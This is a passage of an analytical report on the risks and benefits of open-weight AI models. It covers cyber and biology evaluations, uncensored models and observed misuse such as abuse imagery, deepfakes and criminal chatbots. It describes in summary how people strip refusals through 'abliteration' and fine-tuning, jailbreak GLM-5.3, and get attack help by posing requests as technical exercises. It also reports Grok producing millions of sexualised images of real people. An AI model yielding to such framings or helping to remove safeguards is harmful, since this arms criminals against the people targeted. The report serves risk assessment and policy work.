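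Publication counts are a poor measure of value, because an important discovery and a forgettable benchmark each add one paper, and many authors would have written much the same paper with another model. Specific results are better evidence. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned open models on chemistry questions, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. In 2022 a university team modified GPT-2 to test a method for processing long texts with less memory and computing power. Other developers widely adopted the method, including at least seven more teams in Miller and colleagues' sample. It was clearly useful engineering, though someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast might count cheaper training as a harm.

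### Safety research and the size of the model

Safety researchers have a stronger case than most for needing model weights, because they often want to break a model, look inside it or retrain it to behave badly. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Anthropic could have run the experiment on its own models, but outsiders who want to check the result need open weights.

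Researchers also need a model's weights, or something close to them, to test whether its protections survive tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2025 in which researchers filtered dangerous biology out of the training data and greatly reduced what the resulting models knew about it. One team's filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Counting this research as a benefit of openness is somewhat circular, because much of it addresses a danger that open release creates. Several of the tampering studies cited in the paper also needed only the fine-tuning services of closed models.

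In June 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether the largest open models matter for their research. It began with an estimate that open models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause many deaths, but might still be worth having because of what safety researchers would learn. A critic objected that safety researchers had barely touched the full-size versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and were instead using models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, including small ones trained to imitate R1. If so, developers could publish their best small models, withhold the largest, and preserve most of the research benefit until small models also became dangerous. The critic added that removing virology from a small model's training would be cheap, since few customers would switch suppliers over it.

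The person who replied said that researchers already used Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which could come fairly close to the frontier, and predicted that researchers would move to larger models as the tools for handling them improved. This person was openly unsure, and saw a substantial chance that further open releases would basically not matter.

The publications of 2026 so far fit the critic's account better, but they don't settle the matter. Dunivin found DeepSeek models in 26% of the papers that compared several families in the first half of the year, but in only 3% of single-family papers. For Moonshot's Kimi, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1% (19 papers). Researchers evidently include these models in comparisons much more often than they build a study around one. However, the count covers all of science and records model families but not sizes, so it doesn't distinguish a paper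 on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from one on the full R1. It also stops before Kimi K3 came out.

There are exceptions to the critic's claim. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire and by Zhou and colleagues. A few such studies could matter more than hundreds of papers on small models if large models fail in ways that small ones don't. The dispute depends on how often that is true, which nobody has yet shown.

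### Finding software flaws

Security researchers also use these models to find software flaws before criminals do. Z.ai's public list of such flaws, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), had 2,436 entries from 269 open-source projects in August 2026, including 1,097 rated critical or high in severity. The oldest dated from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

A flaw can do harm until somebody fixes it, but the ledger's headline figures don't include how many flaws have been fixed. They list 53 flaws as public and 2,383 as still confidential. Confidentiality is normal while maintainers prepare a fix, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of the list.

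The ledger is also weak evidence for open weights in particular. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out, it records the work of a whole disclosure programme. One security company, Clouditera, submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories submitted many of the others. The total had reached 2,436 by 18 August, when Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but not yet published its weights, so any contribution the model had made by then came while it was still closed. Some of the finders may have used earlier GLM models that were already open.

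Closed models do the same work on a larger scale. On its vulnerability dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%. At the same rate, maintainers would have fixed about 300 of the flaws Z.ai found. That is only a guess, since it assumes that maintainers have received all of Z.ai's reports and had as long to act on them.

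The rate is low because people have to check and repair what the models find. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. In an older test that noze describes, 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. More models searching for flaws, open or closed, will lengthen the queue for review unless somebody also pays for more reviewers. Publishing a fix also doesn't protect people at once. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that attackers can use an open model to turn a fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

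Open weights give defenders an extra option when they can't send their code to an outside company or when closed models refuse to help. In 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. This is a much better example of the harm from wrongful refusals than anything in the usage data, but it is only one case, and a closed provider that had verified who was asking could have made an exception.

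### If closed developers let researchers in

Closed developers could offer researchers much of what open weights provide without releasing their models' weights. A vetted scientist could use the company's servers to examine a model's internal activity, retrain a copy, and return to the same unchanged version a year later.

Miller and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much research deep remote access could support. It is poorly suited to compression (27% of the papers) and hardware tests (1%), because the purpose is usually to run the model somewhere else. It also makes it hard to combine models from different companies (8%). At least 64% of the papers did none of these things, and deep access could in principle have supported most of them. However, many of the researchers released their altered models for others to build on, which remote access would not have allowed.

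In practice, the company would decide who gets access, whereas researchers can use open weights without asking permission. Miller and colleagues expect closed developers to keep access narrow to protect their trade secrets and revenue. About 38% of the papers in their sample had an author at a Chinese organisation, and an American company seems unlikely to let many of those authors retrain its best model. A student with no reputation would also struggle to get access, as might a critic whose last paper embarrassed the company.

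On the other hand, vetted access would let outsiders study the strongest models, which are mostly closed. For research on how frontier systems behave, that could be worth more than another open release. Even the researcher who defended large open models in the 2025 argument accepted that better access to closed models would make open ones substantially less valuable for safety. But most of the scientists in Miller and colleagues' sample were not offered vetted access, so the possibility of it takes little away from what open weights have already done for research. It does weaken the case for future releases, provided that companies grant the access.

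## Controlled tests: how much open models could help someone do harm

Criminals mostly hide their use of open models, unlike developers and scientists, who leave public traces. Governments, companies and universities therefore run controlled tests of models on tasks that resemble parts of a crime. By autumn 2026, these tests had shown that the best open model could build working cyberattacks almost as often as a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The biology results are older and much less certain.

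### Three kinds of test

A capability benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and counts its successes. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing models and tracking them over time. But the model works alone, and its score doesn't show whether a person with bad intentions would have needed the model's help.

In a worst-case test, the evaluator removes the model's refusals, and may also train it on the dangerous subject, before measuring what it can do. This suits open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can alter it too. A benchmark that runs the model as released may count a refusal as a failure, which makes the model look safer than it will be once altered. But an evaluator with ample money and expertise may elicit more capability from a model than any criminal would.

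In an uplift trial, the organisers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but let only one group use a model. The difference in their success is the uplift. The early RAND and OpenAI studies that found no significant advantage over the internet alone were uplift trials. Such trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are slow and expensive, and developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results come out. The volunteers also have to work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

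### How far open models trail in cyberattack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before it. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

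The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that call for ten years' experience. With five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because the tests covered only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

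AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Four months is a short time to prepare, given how slowly maintainers fix the flaws that models find.

Attacks using open models also cost less. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

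The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a flaw and its patch, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the benchmark's milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back.

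Open models seem to catch up sooner at finding flaws, the skill defenders need most, than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. ExploitBench tests a different skill, turning a known flaw into an attack, so its results can differ from theirs. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, its next model, also differ between the two skills. According to Baptista and Chen, it scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws, just above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

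The British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI) next tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but part of that score is for early milestones such as making the program crash. It did not reach the final milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it in 20 on average.

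Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, a month after Z.ai released the model's weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main numbers. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second benchmark, in which a model must take control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both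 gaps are small enough to be chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the second benchmark, so Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

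Anthropic had a commercial interest in finding a free rival dangerous, but other evaluators found much the same. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and refused none.

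The published results on ExploitBench need careful reading, because testers used different set-ups and didn't all report the same thing.

| Tester | Open model | Closed model | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% | Milestones reached |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Strongest models: 20 of 41 on average | Tasks with a complete attack |
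| Z.ai, August 2026, in Baptista and Chen | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Benchmark score |
| Anthropic, September 2026, in Vonk | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Attempts with a complete attack |

GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and well behind Mythos 5. The figures are therefore consistent with both Anthropic's alarm and Z.ai's more modest account of its own model. The lag is about the same as AISI measured in July, although AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would make the same leap that closed models made in April.

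Memorised code may also inflate some cyber scores. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. A model that recognises familiar code may do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. Closed models also use memorised code, so their scores may be inflated too, with little effect on how far open models lag behind.

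Critics of Anthropic's report mostly disputed the conclusions drawn from its measurements. According to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in a reply on 6 October that the case for banning them was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

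By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. He returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a rush of critical-flaw disclosures that people had named "Black October". He also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like the system working, since more people were trying to patch the internet.

*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. A hacking test can't measure that benefit, so her argument could be right even if every number in Anthropic's report is correct.

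### From a test score to a real attack

Besides a capable model, a successful attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, knows enough to direct the model, and can get into the target's network, avoid detection and turn the result into money or damage. The Last Ones leaves out several of these obstacles. The model starts with access to the network, a route through it is guaranteed to exist, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The researcher who ran the browser test spent less than an hour on it, but was a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise a real result.

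A made-up example shows how these obstacles affect the total. Suppose 100 criminals try to break into company networks in a year. A tenth of them can build a working attack, a fifth of those attacks reach a company that hasn't installed the fix, and half of those go unnoticed long enough for the criminal to steal something:

100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 theft

If a new open model triples the share of criminals who can build the attack, thefts rise from one to three. If defenders use the same model to halve the share of unpatched companies, thefts fall to 1.5. If easier attacks then lead twice as many criminals to try, thefts return to three, all without any change in the model's benchmark score.

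The number of attackers and the state of the defences matter as much as the model's skill, and none of the cyber tests above measures either. The tests are still useful, because a model that can't build an attack at all adds little of this kind of risk. Open models were roughly at that level in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low. After GLM-5.3, that judgement needs a new argument, presumably about how well defenders use the same tools.

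Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start by letting vetted security partners evaluate the model for two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered users indefinitely. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but probably not to get many of the fixes onto people's computers.

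### Biology

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to be as capable as it could in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open models at the time. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

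The comparison with other open models is a proper test of marginal risk, but the comparison with o3 is less reassuring because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and not those of gpt-oss. The findings are also dated, since other models have long since overtaken gpt-oss. By July 2026 CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3.

Two randomised trials from early 2026 tested people instead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, some with language models and some with the internet alone. About 5.2% of those with models completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

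By contrast, people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest decrease in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

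The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with an expert comparison, novices with a model outperformed experts without one.

The most natural explanation for the difference is that models help a lot with knowledge and planning but much less with work done by hand. A novice can read a perfect protocol and still contaminate the sample. If so, people have been safe in large part because novices lack laboratory skill, which a trained biologist with bad intentions already has.

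Both trials used models from about 2025, and neither isolated the effect of an open model that doesn't refuse requests. By the second half of 2026, open models had surpassed the systems in Hong and colleagues' trial in general ability, so its result is out of date as an upper limit on how much open models could help. Neither trial's results include an estimate of deaths, so forecasters have to make one separately.

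### Models with their refusals removed

The tests so far mainly measure what a model can do, but a criminal also needs it to comply. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed language models on Hugging Face that people had altered to weaken their safeguards. Unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation or instructions for crimes, while the 20 modified models tested complied with 80.0%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion, so people don't need a large computer to run a model that seldom refuses.

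A model that complies with a harmful request may not give useful help. A small model may give wrong instructions, and one that writes a convincing phishing email may be very bad at building an attack on a browser. The 80.0% figure shows how little the original refusals protect once somebody has removed them, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the answers are.

The search also found 8,608 repositories, but that is a poor count of unrestricted models. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the results probably include some models made for fiction whose refusals had not been removed, and many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model. The top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025 was uncensored, which suggests that most people who want such a model run it themselves.

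Refusals can be weak even in a model that nobody has altered. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as a technical exercise, without saying they were for a crime. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were right. CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

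Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer filters before comparing their capabilities with Kimi K3's. That is the right way to measure ability, but a criminal who signs up for Claude gets the filtered version. Closed models' lead in usable criminal help is therefore smaller than their lead in the benchmarks, and for some tasks a weaker open model may already help a criminal more than a stronger closed one.

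Criminals can also combine an uncensored model with a more capable one that still has its safeguards. Sokhansanj cites a team that developed ransomware this way. Williams and colleagues had this kind of gain from using two models together in mind.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, keeping dangerous material out of its training is a more durable protection. The biology experiments that Casper and colleagues reviewed had mixed results with this approach. Moonshot has since tried it in a leading commercial model, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

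The filter lowered the score by about a tenth, but the model still scored more than twice as high as the one it replaced. Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out, because attacking a program draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model good at programming. Knowledge about particular pathogens may be easier to separate from the rest of biology, though a user can still give a filtered model the missing documents.

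Filtering also hurts defenders, who lose the same skills as attackers. Axios reported that Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. A developer that filters its model may lose security customers to one that doesn't, and attackers can still download the unfiltered model.

Most developers of open models publish too little testing for anyone to tell how much risk a release adds. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, proposes standards for evaluating open-weight models, whose risks differ from those of the closed models that most existing tests were designed for. It reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met the standards and most met none of them. Detailed results exist for GLM-5.2,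 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 largely because governments and a competitor tested them, and these testers tended to choose models they already expected to be the most capable. There is far less evidence on the smaller models that ordinary fraudsters can run at home.

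## Case records: misuse that has been observed

Sexual imagery made without consent is the best-documented harm from open-weight models. Investigators have found the altered models, the forums where offenders trade them and thousands of the images they produced. There is much less evidence of fraud and cyberattacks using these models. Most of it comes from advertisements, forum posts and a few incidents, and it is often unclear which model the criminals used.

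### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to view child sexual abuse material, searches for it online and takes reports from the public. Its analysts assess each item against UK law. The charity's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, still a small share of all the abuse material it deals with. The figures for reports, and the two-year total used to calculate the 2024 row, come from the charity's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The latest figures, for January to June 2026, cover only still images and come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

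| Period | Reports | Images and videos | Videos | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 | about 7,000 |
| 2025 | 491 | 8,029 | 3,443 | about 4,500 |
| January–June 2026 | – | – | – | 6,310 |

The charity found more AI-generated images in half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images, which had fallen by about a third while videos rose sharply. Analysts had the impression that offenders were moving from stills to video, and the charity thinks the release of several open video models that year may have contributed to the shift. 2024 is a fairer comparison, and the charity found nearly as many stills in six months of 2026 as in that whole year. The totals depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports, so they are a minimum count and only a rough guide to the trend.

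The Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for these offenders, because the models run on the offender's own machine and nobody checks the output. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 specialised models on one dark-web forum, some of them trained on images of identified victims. They had earlier found free models trained on images of the abuse of a woman the Foundation calls Olivia. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can keep making new images of her as a child. This harm depends on open weights, because offenders have to retrain an existing model on illegal images, and a closed provider that checked its customers' training data could refuse to train on them.

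Offenders' own advice supports the link. Some dark-web forums warn members against cloud tools such as xAI's Grok, and ban those who try to use them, because the company running the tool might trace its users. Analysts can sometimes read the name of the model in an image's hidden data, though offenders can easily remove it. This evidence is strongest for technically skilled communities and is less informative about cases like one in Spain in 2023, when 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps. The Foundation's account doesn't identify the models those apps used.

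### Deepfakes and the models that make them

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 model versions labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The label was used loosely, and at least one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also checked the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of these were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women.

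These variants couldn't exist without open weights, because their makers train a small add-on file for a published image model. The training takes as few as 20 photographs of a person and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people.

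The 14.9 million downloads include models for harmless portraits, and one download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, so the figure doesn't measure the number of victims or sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their study supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models add considerably to a harm people once did with Photoshop, but it can't show how much the models add.

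### Grok

People have also made such images with Grok, a closed model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women.

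The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period in which Grok made 4.6 million. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million = about 3 million

This estimate includes men and children as well as women, which explains part of the difference. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the number showing children at about 23,000. That is nearly three times what the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in all of 2025, but the Foundation's analysts check each item against the law, whereas the Grok figure is extrapolated from a sample and may include sexualised images that were legal.

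The invented example at the start of this report assumed that offering a model only as a service would prevent much of the harm. The Grok case shows that this depends on the company. xAI could have refused these requests but for about two weeks mostly didn't. X restricted the feature on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people. Nobody can restrict the add-on files that people have already downloaded from Civitai.

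### Cybercrime

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find out how people misuse language models that don't refuse requests. Testing every model on Hugging Face would have taken far too long, so the researchers mapped how models and training datasets were derived from one another. They labelled 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored, along with some of the datasets, and trained software to infer the status of the rest. It classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, and a random check of 84 of these found no mistakes.

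The researchers then looked for services built on such models. They found 52 websites through seven directories of AI tools, and another 229 applications on GitHub. Three underground forums had 32 listings, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members showed newcomers how to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals. One role-play site reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

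This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it is a count of tools and services, not crimes. Much of the activity is erotic role-play, which is generally lawful between adults, though some of what Lin and colleagues found involved children. The number of listings, 32, is also small compared with the 11,598 models. Either most uncensored models have little to do with organised crime, or the criminals who use them don't discuss it on the three forums the researchers read.

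A recent case shows how hard it can be to identify the model behind a criminal service. On 24 August 2026, the security company Sophos spotted an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a chatbot "without moral or ethical restrictions". Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the main subscriptions cost $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. The seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters, but Sophos thought it was more likely a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, though with low confidence. When Sophos researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the cheapest version supplied the code. They didn't run it, so the test doesn't show whether the code works.

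The evidence is even weaker for an attack on Taiwan's government that the security company Dream described in August 2026. Axios reported that the attackers had used open-source AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as running commands. Anyone can connect an open-source agent to a closed model, so the attack shows that attackers automate their work with freely available software, but not that they used an open-weight model.

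Criminals have used closed models too. Another criminal service, Kriminal, resold access to Grok. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. This espionage campaign is better documented than any attack known to involve an open model, largely because it ran through Anthropic's own service.

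Evidence about fraud and terrorism is mostly anecdotal. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, one member of a cybercrime forum wanted to get around a model's refusal to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing such refusals. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Neither case shows that a crime followed, or that the person couldn't have got the same help elsewhere. NPR also notes that people have used popular closed chatbots to plan mass violence.

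### The supply of models without refusals

NPR reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliterating a model means finding the pattern in its internal activity that goes with refusing a request, then editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. This used to take a specialist, but a free tool can now do it in minutes.

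Lin and colleagues' larger figure of 11,598 also includes models that never had refusals. The most popular of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. Its developer released it without moderation as a base for others to build on. Most people who downloaded it probably weren't looking for an uncensored model, so the 19 million shouldn't be counted as demand for one.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the top 5% of providers of modified models received over 60% of the downloads, although Hugging Face hides the count for some models. More than half of the models in that survey came in a format designed for home computers. Deepfake models on Civitai came from 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975 of them.

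Because of this concentration, most of the recorded traffic would have to go elsewhere if Hugging Face closed the accounts of the top 5% of providers. That might not cut the supply for long, because the leading providers are popular for their convenience and other people could replace their models within hours. The developer of one popular abliteration tool told NPR that he was already preparing to keep it available in case sites took down models made with it.

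### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face and Civitai both have rules against some of this material. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face didn't screen for uncensored models and acted only when users reported them. Hugging Face also forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, but Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux there in December 2024. None of the descriptions they read mentioned consent.

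Civitai had far more of these models, partly because of a gap in its rules. It prohibited suggestive images of real people on the site, but it didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by illustrating a model with modest pictures, even while hinting in its description at what else it could produce.

Sites can enforce a rule when they look for violations. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors. The Internet Watch Foundation later found such models on the dark web. Enforcement had therefore made them harder for a curious or impulsive person to find without eliminating them, which has some value because a good deal of this abuse comes from teenagers. Uncensored language models may be harder to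 contain, because a third of those that Lin and colleagues identified had already spread from Hugging Face to five other sites.

### Why closed and open misuse can't be compared case by case

A company that runs a closed model keeps records of what its customers do. It can search them for signs of crime, ban the people responsible and publish a report. When someone runs an open model at home, investigators usually find out only by luck, perhaps because police seize the computer or a criminal boasts on a forum. The number of cases on record depends on all of these steps:

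recorded cases = actual cases × share that somebody detects × share of those made public

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals misuse closed models 1,000 times in a year and open models 3,000 times. Closed providers detect 20% of the misuse, or 200 cases, and publish 10% of those, which makes 20 recorded cases. Investigators detect only 1% of the open misuse, or 30 cases, and publish 50% of those, which makes 15. Someone reading the reports would conclude that closed models were the bigger problem, even though open models were misused three times as often.

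Counts of tools overrepresent open models, because anyone can count the abliterated models on Hugging Face, but only Anthropic and OpenAI can count the stolen accounts and deceptive prompts that criminals use with Claude and ChatGPT. Critics of open models can therefore cite thousands of downloadable tools, and defenders can cite many incidents involving closed models, but neither count shows where most of the misuse happens. Companies with closed models also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those that show their monitoring works.

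Grok's images were an exception because Grok posted them publicly on X, where the Center for Countering Digital Hate could sample them. The Center couldn't have counted the same images if users had made them in private. Comparing the millions of Grok images with the thousands the Internet Watch Foundation found therefore can't show that Grok did more harm than open image models.

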